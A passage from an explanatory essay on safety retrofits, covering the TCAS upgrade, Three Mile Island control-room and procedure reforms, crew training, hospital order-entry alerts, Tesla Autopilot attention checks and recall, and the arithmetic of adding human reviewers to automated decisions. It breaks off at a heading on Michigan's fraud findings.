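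Updating the equipment took much longer. European regulators required TCAS version 7.1 on new aircraft from 1 March 2012 and on existing ones by 1 December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. ICAO's deadline for existing aircraft was January 2017. The European requirement also covered foreign aircraft, which matters because TCAS can coordinate only with aircraft that carry it. The Tupolev had TCAS only because of an earlier European requirement, since Russia did not require it on domestic flights.

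The two versions could work together, so airlines did not have to upgrade at the same time. In the simulations that Zeitlin and colleagues describe, pairs of aircraft with one old and one new version performed better than pairs with two old versions but worse than pairs with two new ones, so airlines that upgraded early gained some protection before the others had finished. A European study reported by Flight International estimated that the old version carried a risk of one collision every three years in Europe, and that upgrading every aircraft would reduce this to one every 12 years. The study recommended starting as soon as possible and warned that even a two-year delay would seriously reduce the benefit.

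### How often pilots comply

A clear rule helps only if pilots follow it. Since 1994, Lincoln Laboratory has recorded the advisories that aircraft receive around Boston and how those aircraft move. Zeitlin and colleagues reported in 2006 that most of the pilots had not responded promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high share had flown opposite to the advisory.

The failures include pilots who went the right way but too slowly or too late, so the figures are less alarming than they seem. Some pilots may also have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. But they may have been looking at the wrong aircraft, and going the opposite way to an advisory can defeat the one that the other crew is following. The figures predate version 7.1, so they can't show whether the later training helped.

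Simulations suggest that pilot compliance matters more than the software. The table shows near-collisions with TCAS as a share of those without it, in Lincoln Laboratory's tests on two models of air traffic.

| Model of air traffic | Old logic, one pilot ignores TCAS | New logic, one pilot ignores TCAS | Either logic, both pilots obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 23.1% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| ICAO | 42.2% | 32.0% | 1.0% |

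The new logic removes roughly an eighth to a quarter of the risk that remains when one pilot ignores TCAS. If that pilot obeyed, more than nine tenths of that risk would disappear. The upgrade was still worthwhile. The same team calculated that the old logic would be safer only if pilots followed about 99% of advisories or more, and the Boston records contained no evidence of compliance near that rate.

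## Rebuilding control rooms, procedures and training after Three Mile Island

The repair of TCAS changed one device and one rule. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, American regulators and power companies tried to change the whole way that about 70 existing reactors were run. They changed control rooms, emergency procedures, training, staffing and the way plants learned from each other's mistakes. Unplanned shutdowns have since become much rarer, but this is weak evidence that the changes to control rooms and procedures worked, because most of those changes aimed to help operators after something had already gone wrong.

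### What the operators saw

The damaged reactor used water under high pressure to carry heat from its core to the steam generators. A tank called the pressuriser, which held both water and steam, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, the pressure rose and the valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

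The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired a human-factors firm, the Essex Corporation, to find out why the crew took so long to notice what was wrong. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a full-size model of the control room from 280 photographs and had the crew walk them through the first 150 minutes of the accident.

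| Time from the start | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The relief valve opens and sticks | The valve's light goes out, so the crew take it to be closed |
| 2 minutes | Pressure falls, and emergency pumps start adding water | The water level in the pressuriser is rising |
| 4 minutes | Water is still escaping | The crew cut back the emergency water to stop the pressuriser filling up |
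| 6 minutes | The cooling water reaches boiling point | No display shows this |
| 8 minutes | Water reaches the steam generators again | An operator has found two closed valves and opens them |
| 101 minutes | Steam bubbles are shaking the main cooling pumps | The crew stop the last two pumps, as their procedure requires |
| 138 minutes | The leak stops | The crew suspect the relief valve and close a second valve behind it |

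Much of the damage occurred because operators misinterpreted the rising water level in the pressuriser. They had learned that a high level there meant plenty of water around the core, and that they must never let the pressuriser fill completely. But this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the rest of the system was losing water. The crew followed their training and held back water that the core needed.

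Other things in the room and in their preparation also misled them:

- The valve's light showed whether the control system was sending a signal to open the valve, and not whether the valve was open.
- The pipe beyond the valve was at about 280°F, against 220°F at the neighbouring safety valves. The valve had leaked before the accident, so the crew expected a hot pipe, and no procedure told them how hot was too hot.
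- The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were on a panel outside the main operating area, and nothing recorded how their readings changed.
- The room had 750 alarms, which its designers had neither grouped by function nor ranked by importance.
- According to the emergency procedure, a loss of cooling water would lower both the pressure and the pressuriser level. Here only the pressure fell.
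- Simulators took up only 5% of training time, and the crew had never seen the pressuriser lose its steam on one.

The operators had already been trying to improve the room themselves, and had made about 800 changes to its labels.

Malone and colleagues concluded that the crew's errors came from poor equipment, information, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. The shift supervisor had outscored every other operator at the station on a recent exam, so hiring better candidates would probably not have helped. The company's training also fully met government standards, which makes the regulator partly responsible. The presidential commission on the accident agreed that the crew's errors had many causes, and thought that "an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable".

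Such a list of faults is easier to write in hindsight, and Malone and colleagues did not test whether a crew in a better control room would have found the leak sooner. One rough comparison is Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where essentially the same sequence had begun in 1977 and an operator worked out what was happening. So the equipment and training made the mistake likely but not certain, although Perrow later used Three Mile Island as evidence for his view that some accidents are unavoidable.

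### What the plants changed

The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) found that the industry's main deficiency was too little attention to people, at every level. The task force added that safe design and safe operation are not separate, an idea close to the Tavistock researchers' joint optimisation.

Every plant had to review its control room. Reviewers listed what operators would have to do in an emergency and what information each task needed, then checked whether the room provided it. They also looked for bad layouts and unhelpful alarms. Each company told the NRC what it would change and when, and had to justify leaving any fault that affected safety. To address the worst gap at Three Mile Island, a separate requirement made companies with this type of reactor install instruments that detect the water level. *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission*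 (1989), an NRC review ten years after the accident, reported that control-room improvements were "well under way" and that the NRC knew of no remaining serious design flaws.

Companies also had to install a *safety parameter display*, a screen that brings together the few measurements that show whether a reactor is safe. The crew at Three Mile Island had needed to find these measurements among 1,900 displays on upright panels, and a short operator could not see about a quarter of the displays from the front. By 1989 nearly every control room had the new screen, but when NRC staff evaluated the screens at 57 reactors, a large percentage did not meet the requirements.

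The emergency procedures changed more fundamentally. The old ones required operators to diagnose the event before choosing a procedure. The new *symptom-based procedures* tell them to make the plant stable and safe first, and to look for the cause afterwards. If pressure was falling and the cooling water was close to boiling, a crew using the old procedures would look for a matching event, and at Three Mile Island nothing quite matched. A crew using the new ones would keep adding water, whether the cause was a stuck valve, a broken pipe or an unforeseen fault.

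Basing procedures on symptoms partly solves Bainbridge's problem of unforeseen faults, but only if the symptoms are the right ones. A procedure based on the pressuriser level would have led the crew into the same mistake, so the new procedures also needed the new instruments. The NRC required the procedures in December 1982 and began inspecting them in 1986.

Simulator training was meant to give operators practice in diagnosis. A rule that took effect in 1987 required every company to have a suitable simulator by March 1991, twelve years after the accident, and required operators to pass a test on it. Each simulator also had to reproduce past events at its own plant, so that crews would at least practise handling known problems.

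Another change added a *shift technical adviser*, an engineer who helps the crew interpret unusual events. Malone and colleagues make a good case for this role. At Three Mile Island, people who came fresh to the problem realised that the relief valve was open because the night's earlier troubles had not shaped what they expected to see. But the NRC later let companies combine the adviser's job with that of a senior operator who had a suitable degree. This keeps engineering knowledge on shift but removes the person who would come fresh to the problem. The degree may also matter less than the fresh view. In *TMI Lessons*, a critical history on his blog, Devanney notes that two of the five operators present at Davis-Besse were graduate engineers, but the one who understood the problem had only finished high school.

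Davis-Besse also shows why plants needed a better way to share experience. According to Devanney, the NRC had included the event in a routine monthly report to all plants, without warning them that it contradicted what they were teaching operators. In 1979 the NRC created an office to analyse such events, and the companies founded their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. By 1989 the NRC's office had issued 35 case studies and 180 engineering evaluations. Companies had to pass the lessons on to their operators and keep unimportant reports from burying important ones.

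Making so many changes at once was risky. In 1981, senior NRC officials became concerned that the way plants were carrying out the new requirements could make the plants less safe. That October, the NRC set up a committee to examine new requirements before issuing them, and in 1985 it adopted a formal rule for imposing changes on licensed plants.

### Fewer shutdowns

The usual measure of how the plants performed afterwards is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns. A shutdown puts demands on the safety equipment and the crew even when no accident follows, and the accident at Three Mile Island started with one.

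| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, all plants | 1980 | Almost 90% lower in 1995 |
| Significant events per reactor | 2.38 in 1985 | About 0.1 in 1997 |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor | 0.64 in fiscal 1999 | 0.29 in fiscal 2008 |
| Safety-system activations per reactor | 0.29 in fiscal 1999 | 0.14 in fiscal 2008 |

*Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996) attributes the 90% figure to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The last two rows come from the regulator's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*. With about 104 reactors in service, the shutdown rates in that report are equivalent to roughly 67 shutdowns in 1999 and 30 in 2008.

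The shutdown rate did not fall steadily. NRC staff suggested in a 1989 quarterly report that the general improvement might be levelling off, although automatic shutdowns were still declining. In 2003, the shutdown rate jumped to 0.75 per reactor. Nine of that year's shutdowns happened on one August afternoon, when a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States, and no change to a control room would have prevented them.

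These are large improvements, and several independent changes could explain them. It helps to split the risk in two:

accidents per year = disturbances per year × probability that a disturbance becomes an accident

More reliable pumps and valves reduce the number of disturbances. Clearer displays, symptom-based procedures and a technical adviser mostly reduce the probability that a disturbance becomes an accident. Suppose disturbances fall by 90%. If crews handle them no better than before, accidents also fall by 90%. If crews halve the probability that a disturbance becomes an accident, accidents fall by 95%. The shutdown count would be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge whether the human-factors changes worked.

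In 1989, the NRC attributed much of the fall in rapid shutdowns to more reliable systems outside the core safety equipment, such as those that supply water to the steam generators. It said that sharing operating experience had also "undoubtedly contributed".

Regulation had also become tougher. Inspectors now worked permanently at every site, and the NRC's fines on reactor owners rose from $58,000 in 1977 to nearly $3.6 million in 1987. Owners also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, which the NRC estimated cost $300,000 a day in replacement electricity.

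No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weak evidence too. In the early 1980s, NRC analysts estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 8 in 100,000 per year for a reactor of the Three Mile Island type. At that rate, a hundred reactors running for thirty years would have a 79% chance of no meltdown even with no further improvements. Devanney puts the historical rate of releases at least as large as Three Mile Island's much higher, at about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Even at that rate, there would be a 47% chance of no such release over the same period.

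The NRC could have run a more direct test in simulators by giving some crews the old procedures and others the new ones, putting them all through the same hidden leak, and counting how many in each group kept the core covered.

### Benefits the NRC assumed

Many proposals were still open in the 1980s, and the NRC ranked them by how much they would reduce risk relative to their cost, so its analysts had to estimate how much each change would reduce operator error. The figures for procedures below come from the NRC's *Task I.C*, and the others come from its companion assessment of control rooms.

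| Proposed change | Assumed cut in operator error | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A display showing safety equipment that is switched off or wrongly set | 2% | Medium |
| A computer system that helps diagnose disturbances | 2% | Medium |
| A design standard for future control rooms | 3% | Medium |
| Checks on the accident analyses behind emergency procedures | 7% | High |
| Better procedures of all kinds | 30% | Medium |

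Nobody had measured these numbers. When the analysts entered the assumed 30% into their model of one reactor, the estimated chance of a meltdown fell by about 28%, a result that largely reflects the assumption. They attributed about three quarters of that benefit to emergency procedures, which the NRC was already requiring, so they gave the remaining work only medium priority. They also warned that the effect of control room changes on human error was hard to quantify and very uncertain.

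The 2% and 3% apply to additions beyond the main reviews, which every plant had to carry out anyway, so they don't measure the value of redesigning a control room. They show how little the NRC expected from one more display once it had ordered the other changes.

At Three Mile Island, two closed valves that should have been open blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators for eight minutes. No alarm sounded, and a tag covered one of the valves' indicator lights. A proposed display of wrongly set equipment could have alerted operators to such a mistake. Analysts estimated that installing it at 71 older reactors would cost about $645,000 per plant, and the NRC closed the matter without a new requirement.

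### Was it mostly paperwork?

Critics doubt that the industry learned as much as the NRC claimed. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO) counted 76 safety improvements that the NRC considered high priority but plants had not made, across at least 62 plants. It counted another 389 that companies claimed to have made but the NRC had not verified. An unverified improvement may work well, but the NRC's experience with the safety parameter displays suggests that POGO was right to worry about relying on companies' claims.

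Devanney argues that the official response to a failure of regulation was more regulators, more procedures and more paperwork, and that "nothing much was learned". He would make the people who build and run a plant pay for its accidents, and let insurers decide what is safe. He is openly hostile to the NRC, but part of his complaint is well supported. The presidential commission had warned that a vast body of rules makes companies concentrate on satisfying the rules instead of on safety, and the training at Three Mile Island was a clear example of this.

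His conclusion is still too strong. He mentions the need to change the manuals, training, simulators and control rooms only in passing, calling these the obvious technical lessons. But they are most of the changes directly related to why the crew misread the leak. An owner facing the full cost of an accident would have had more reason to make them, but would still have needed someone to discover that the valve's light showed the wrong thing.

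### Retraining the crew and leaving the machine alone

In the same years, airlines were starting a different kind of retrofit, one that changed how crews were trained and left the aircraft as it was. In December 1978 a DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but failed to get him to act. *Crew resource management*, which grew out of a NASA workshop the following year, trains crews to share information, divide up tasks, challenge a captain who is making a mistake and listen when somebody challenges them.

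The crew at Three Mile Island might have benefited from this too. The shift supervisor and one of the two control-room operators spent most of the first hour on a problem in another part of the plant, which left fewer people to think about why the reactor was losing pressure.

Researchers have evaluated this training more directly than they have the new control rooms. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed how they behaved, but the review could not establish whether it had made flying safer. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. It called for more evidence on how the training affects an organisation's safety.

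That evidence is hard to get because, as with terrain warnings, an airline can go years without a crash whether or not the retrofit works. Changes in behaviour are a reasonable substitute if the behaviour prevents accidents, but speaking up is not enough. The Tupolev's copilot near Überlingen pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the instructor overruled him. At Three Mile Island, nobody in the room knew for most of the first two hours that the relief valve was open, so a bolder operator would have had nothing to say. Teamwork training helps a crew use what one of them already knows, but when an instrument has misled all of them, they need a better instrument or someone who has just arrived.

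## Changing alerts and attention checks in hospitals and cars

Some retrofits change only the warnings people receive or how the machine checks that somebody is paying attention. They appeal to hospitals and carmakers because a software update is much quicker and cheaper than a new control room. But a new alert takes attention away from something else, and people soon learn when it will come and how to make it stop. Showing that these retrofits change people's behaviour is also much easier than showing that they prevent injuries.

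### Two children's hospitals

With *computerised order entry*, hospital doctors type their orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper. The computer can warn them that a dose is too high or that the patient is allergic to the drug. A children's hospital in Pittsburgh installed a commercial system to reduce medical errors and deaths. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) found that the death rate among children transferred from other hospitals more than doubled afterwards. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) found no increase in the death rate in a children's intensive care unit in Seattle that had also introduced order entry.

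| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 intensive care admissions |
| Months compared | 13 before, 5 after | 13 before, 13 after |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% |
| Transferred children only | As above | 9.6% before, 6.29% after |

The rise in the death rate in Pittsburgh is too large to attribute to chance. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 children who arrived after the change would have died, but 36 did. After adjusting for other differences between the children, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

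The fall in Seattle was not statistically significant, which may only mean that the study was too small. Even so, the two hospitals probably did have different experiences. The closest comparison with Pittsburgh is Seattle's transferred children, whose death rates correspond to 12 deaths among 125 children before the change and 10 among 159 after it. If their death rate had risen as steeply as Pittsburgh's, about 36 of the 159 would have died.

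Differences in how people worked could plausibly explain why Seattle had a better result than Pittsburgh. Carr and First (2014) report in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* that doctors in Pittsburgh spent more time placing orders and less time caring for patients. Children also waited longer for drugs because the hospital had moved them from the bedside to its pharmacy. Such delays matter most for a child who arrives critically ill. The whole hospital had switched to the new system in six days. Del Beccaro and colleagues credit Seattle's better result to careful design, implementation and support.

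A hospital's software has little to do with where it keeps its drugs, so Pittsburgh could presumably have left some at the bedside. A letter to the journal by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) drew attention to this in its title, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

However, neither study had a comparison group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the death rates. The Pittsburgh study covered only five months after the change, and infections that kill children are more common in some seasons than others. The studies also counted different patients. Pittsburgh included all transferred children and Seattle only those in intensive care, which is probably why Seattle's transferred patients died more than three times as often even before the change. Seven experts reviewed both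 studies in Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, and called them "almost non-comparable" because the hospitals had designed and introduced their systems so differently.

Most other evidence favours order entry. Stanford Medicine (2010) reported that a third children's hospital, Packard in California, had fewer deaths after introducing it. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis of studies that excluded children, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71), although 13 of its 16 studies were also before-and-after comparisons. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* describes 20 trials in children. Fifteen measured medication errors, and nine of those found significantly fewer, but three of the 20 suggested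 that electronic prescribing could increase harm.

So a hospital's arrangements around an ordering system probably affect whether patients benefit from it. This doesn't show that a hospital can repair a bad arrangement, because Seattle did not start with Pittsburgh's problems and then correct them. To test whether repair works, a hospital in Pittsburgh's position would have to keep the software, put the urgent drugs back at the bedside, and count deaths again.

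### Warnings that doctors ignore

Ordering systems also cause problems when they warn too often. Doctors can usually *override* a warning and go ahead with the order. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after many that did not matter. The pilots who disregarded familiar terrain warnings had a form of it. The obvious retrofit is to remove the least useful warnings.

Whether removing warnings helps depends on what doctors do with the ones that are left. Suppose an ordering system produces 1,000 warnings a week, and 20 of them concern orders that would injure a patient. Doctors consider only half of the warnings properly, so they prevent 10 injuries. The hospital then removes 800 warnings, including two of the 20 important ones by mistake.

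| Share of remaining warnings that doctors consider properly | Injuries prevented each week |
|---|---|
| 50%, as before | 9 |
| 56% | 10 |
| 80% | 14 |

These numbers are invented, but any hospital that removes warnings loses a few good ones, so it gains only if doctors pay more attention to the rest. Some doctors may also assume that an order without a warning has been approved, which is a form of automation bias. In that case, the two missing warnings would do more harm than the table suggests.

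The share of warnings that doctors override is a poor measure of success. A hospital could lower it by deleting the warnings that doctors override most, without preventing any injuries. Some overrides are also correct, because the doctor has information about the patient that isn't in the computer. Counting injuries is better but takes more work, and only six of the 16 studies in the meta-analysis of order entry did it.

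On Britain's railways, "reset and continue" incidents fell as unnecessary TPWS stops became rarer. This gives some real-world support for removing needless alarms, though better training and monitoring may also explain the fall.

### How drivers learn the reminders

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Bainbridge's argument about supervising machines applies almost unchanged to this driver, and carmakers have responded with attention checks. Some cars detect slight turns of the steering wheel, some detect a hand touching it, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes or head. These checks measure behaviour because no car can detect what a driver is thinking about.

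The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how drivers respond to these checks over time. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month each. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on. At that time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention by detecting steering-wheel movement and did not use the cabin camera.

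When the system detected no movement, it first displayed a message and a flashing blue light without sound. If the driver did not respond, the light flashed faster and the car added a short tone, then two tones. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and *locked out* the driver, making Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the trip. The driver could usually end the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a control on it.

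| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the silent first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had learned the sequence of alerts: they let the silent ones begin more often but usually ended them before the car made a sound. In week 4, they spent more of the time around these silent alerts with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road and the car's display (up 9 points), and doing things unrelated to driving (up 9 points). They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

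It is hard to say whether this made them safer. Multiplying the estimated alert rates by the estimated durations gives about 970 seconds of alerts per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 1,040 in week 4. But the time in alerts that went beyond the first stage fell by more than 60%, so drivers may have been better off if one long lapse is much more dangerous than several short ones. Time in alerts is also only a rough guide to inattention, because drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of the silent alerts for which researchers could see their hands.

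Those alerts were in effect false alarms about the driver's hands, and drivers learned from them to nudge the wheel. In 126 cases, a driver did this with a knee or another part of the body. IIHS president David Harkey said in a statement quoted by Quartz that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel will nudge it.

The silent alert was meant to make drivers watch the road, but it also drew their eyes away from it for about three seconds. Before the alert began, drivers spent about 77% of their time looking at the road and mirrors. During the alert this fell to 56%, while the time spent looking at the central display rose from 12% to 32%.

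This was a small study of new users, twelve of them men, and it had no group that drove without reminders. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues could not separate learning the alerts from getting used to an unfamiliar car, and they examined behaviour only around alerts, not over whole trips. The study is good evidence that drivers can learn to work around a reminder within a month, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many do.

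IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes similar adaptation in a month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist. Drivers were much more likely to check a phone or eat while using the system than while driving unaided. Some became more distracted over the month, and others were distracted from the start.

### The Autopilot recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 467 that fitted three patterns. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit something in front of it, and 13 of these crashes were fatal.

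Most of these drivers had time to react. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes assessed, and for over ten seconds in 19. Among 135 incidents with suitable records, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks, so the checks were not measuring readiness to avoid a crash.

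NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that did much of the driving. The comparison was mostly about design. NHTSA could not calculate reliable crash rates because Tesla does not learn of every crash, and its cars mostly report those in which airbags or similar devices deploy.

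In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars. It told NHTSA that it did not agree with the agency's analysis but would change the software to resolve the investigation. The update arrived over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that automatic steering has stopped | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull. With this setting, a driver who overrides the steering also cancels the speed control, so the car slows noticeably |
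| Drivers can use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers stop paying attention for long periods | A one-week suspension after three or five lockouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera |
| Alerts are small and hard to see | Larger text, nearer the driver's line of sight, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

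The optional setting addresses mode confusion, in which a driver thinks the car is still steering when it is not. Normally, turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the speed control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering. In so little time, a driver is more likely to notice the car suddenly slowing than to read a message.

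But the most promising change was also the easiest to avoid, because owners of cars already on the road had to find the setting in a menu and switch it on. They could also switch it off again, even while driving.

### An inquiry into the remedy

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. Its reasons, given in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), included 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

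| Type of crash | Before the recall, 2018 to August 2023 | With the update, by April 2024 | What the update did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hit something in front of it | 211 | 9 | Stricter checks and clearer alerts |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 6 | Nothing aimed directly at it |
| The driver switched off the steering without realising | 111 | 5 | The optional setting |

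More than half of the later crashes were thus of types that the recall did not directly address or addressed only through an optional setting. Tesla had issued a separate update to reduce skidding on wet roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include it. After releasing the remedy, Tesla had also changed the extra monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot, so some cars' attention checks may have changed more than once.

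Before opening the inquiry, NHTSA had also run preliminary tests on cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This is a serious weakness, because covering the camera is easy. But the test is weak evidence about cars whose cameras can see the driver. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, made a broader criticism. He told Fortune (2024) that the letter showed the recall had done little to solve the problem, and that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

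The crash counts can't show whether the recall reduced crashes. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the three types between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 after the recall come to only four or five a month, but that count was preliminary, covered only cars with the update, and left little time for reports to arrive. Late reports are a particular concern with Tesla. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why the company had submitted some crash reports several months or more after the crashes, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

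NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed for a fair comparison, including weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on people. With the mileage, investigators could compare crash rates in similar weeks, but they would still have to account for differences between owners who installed the update early and those who installed it late.

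The outcome of the inquiry remains unclear. A Money Talks News list of open federal investigations into Tesla from late April 2026 does not include it, but this does not show that NHTSA has closed it or approved the remedy. Concern about drivers' attention has meanwhile moved to Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software fixes* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA raised its investigation of that system to a stage that often precedes a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns, among other things, whether the system warns drivers adequately.

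Tesla successfully distributed the recall remedy. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), about 90% of the recalled cars had received it by the end of March 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. Tesla reached most of the cars in under four months, but regulators were still asking afterwards how it had tested the changes. Airlines, by contrast, had years to install the TCAS correction after engineers had tested it on millions of simulated encounters.

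### Which designs did better

Alerts with consequences worked better than reminders that drivers could dismiss indefinitely. In the Tesla study, lockouts became rarer each week, and the driver with the most lockouts also began responding faster. Mueller and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign that lockouts deter misuse, although much of the evidence comes from that one driver. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, so some may not have understood the message. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, about 40% of users of Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise said the system had once switched off and refused to restart, but some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout.

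Sound is also better than a silent message for a driver who is looking at a phone. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research that found people were more likely to respond when an alert used several senses at once. They suggest starting the alerts earlier and escalating them faster, especially for drivers who keep triggering them, so that drivers have less time to do something else. They have not tested this, and if half of the alerts still go to people whose hands are on the wheel, it could backfire, because more frequent false alarms would give attentive drivers more practice at dismissing them.

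A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should reduce those false alarms, because it measures attention more directly than the steering-wheel check does. It can still fail, for example when the driver wears sunglasses, when the car is dark, or when the driver looks at the road while thinking about something else. A carmaker could at least prevent Autopilot from starting when the camera is covered, instead of falling back on the steering-wheel check, which drivers have already learned to satisfy with a knee.

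The other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested avoided part of the problem by letting drivers steer whenever they liked and then resuming the automatic steering. With Autopilot, a driver who tried to adjust the car's path met resistance, and overriding it switched the automatic steering off. Drivers who can make small corrections without losing the automatic steering have a reason to keep steering, so they need fewer reminders. NHTSA did not measure how many crashes this design prevents, but it is more promising than relying on alerts because drivers stay involved by driving.

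## Adding human reviewers to automated decisions

When software decides who gets a loan or whose benefits stop, the most common retrofit is to add a human reviewer, who checks each decision before it takes effect or at least has the right to overrule it. Developers use a similar arrangement for AI agents that must ask permission before acting. Organisations can add a reviewer quickly because they don't have to change the software. Whether this reduces errors depends on how often the software is wrong and how well the reviewer can spot its mistakes.

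### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose the software gets a share p of its decisions wrong. The reviewer catches a share d of those errors, but also overturns a share f of the decisions that were right. Then:

final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Here p(1 − d) is the errors the reviewer misses, and (1 − p)f is the errors the reviewer adds.

A reviewer who catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions can lower or raise the final error rate, depending on how often the software is wrong. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer lowers the error rate to 9.6%. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer raises the error rate to 2.38%, because out of 10,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 198 of the 9,900 correct decisions. This reviewer reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than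 about 3.2% of the time.

If an organisation adds a second reviewer who is as good as the first, the result depends on whether either reviewer can overturn a decision alone or both must agree to overturn it.

| Arrangement | Software wrong 1% of the time | Software wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| One reviewer | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 4.1% | 6.4% |
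| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 0.7% | 12.8% |

So the better the software is, the harder its decisions should be to overturn. These figures assume that the two reviewers err independently. In practice, colleagues who see the same output and had the same training will often miss the same errors, so the second reviewer will make less difference.

The formula also treats all errors alike. A fraud investigator who wrongly clears someone costs the state some money, while one who confirms a false accusation may bankrupt a family. A state could reasonably accept a few more errors overall in return for fewer false accusations.

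The values of d and f are also not fixed. Automation bias lowers d, because the reviewer has usually seen the software's answer before judging it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists without the AI would therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors they would catch.

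### Michigan's fraud findings

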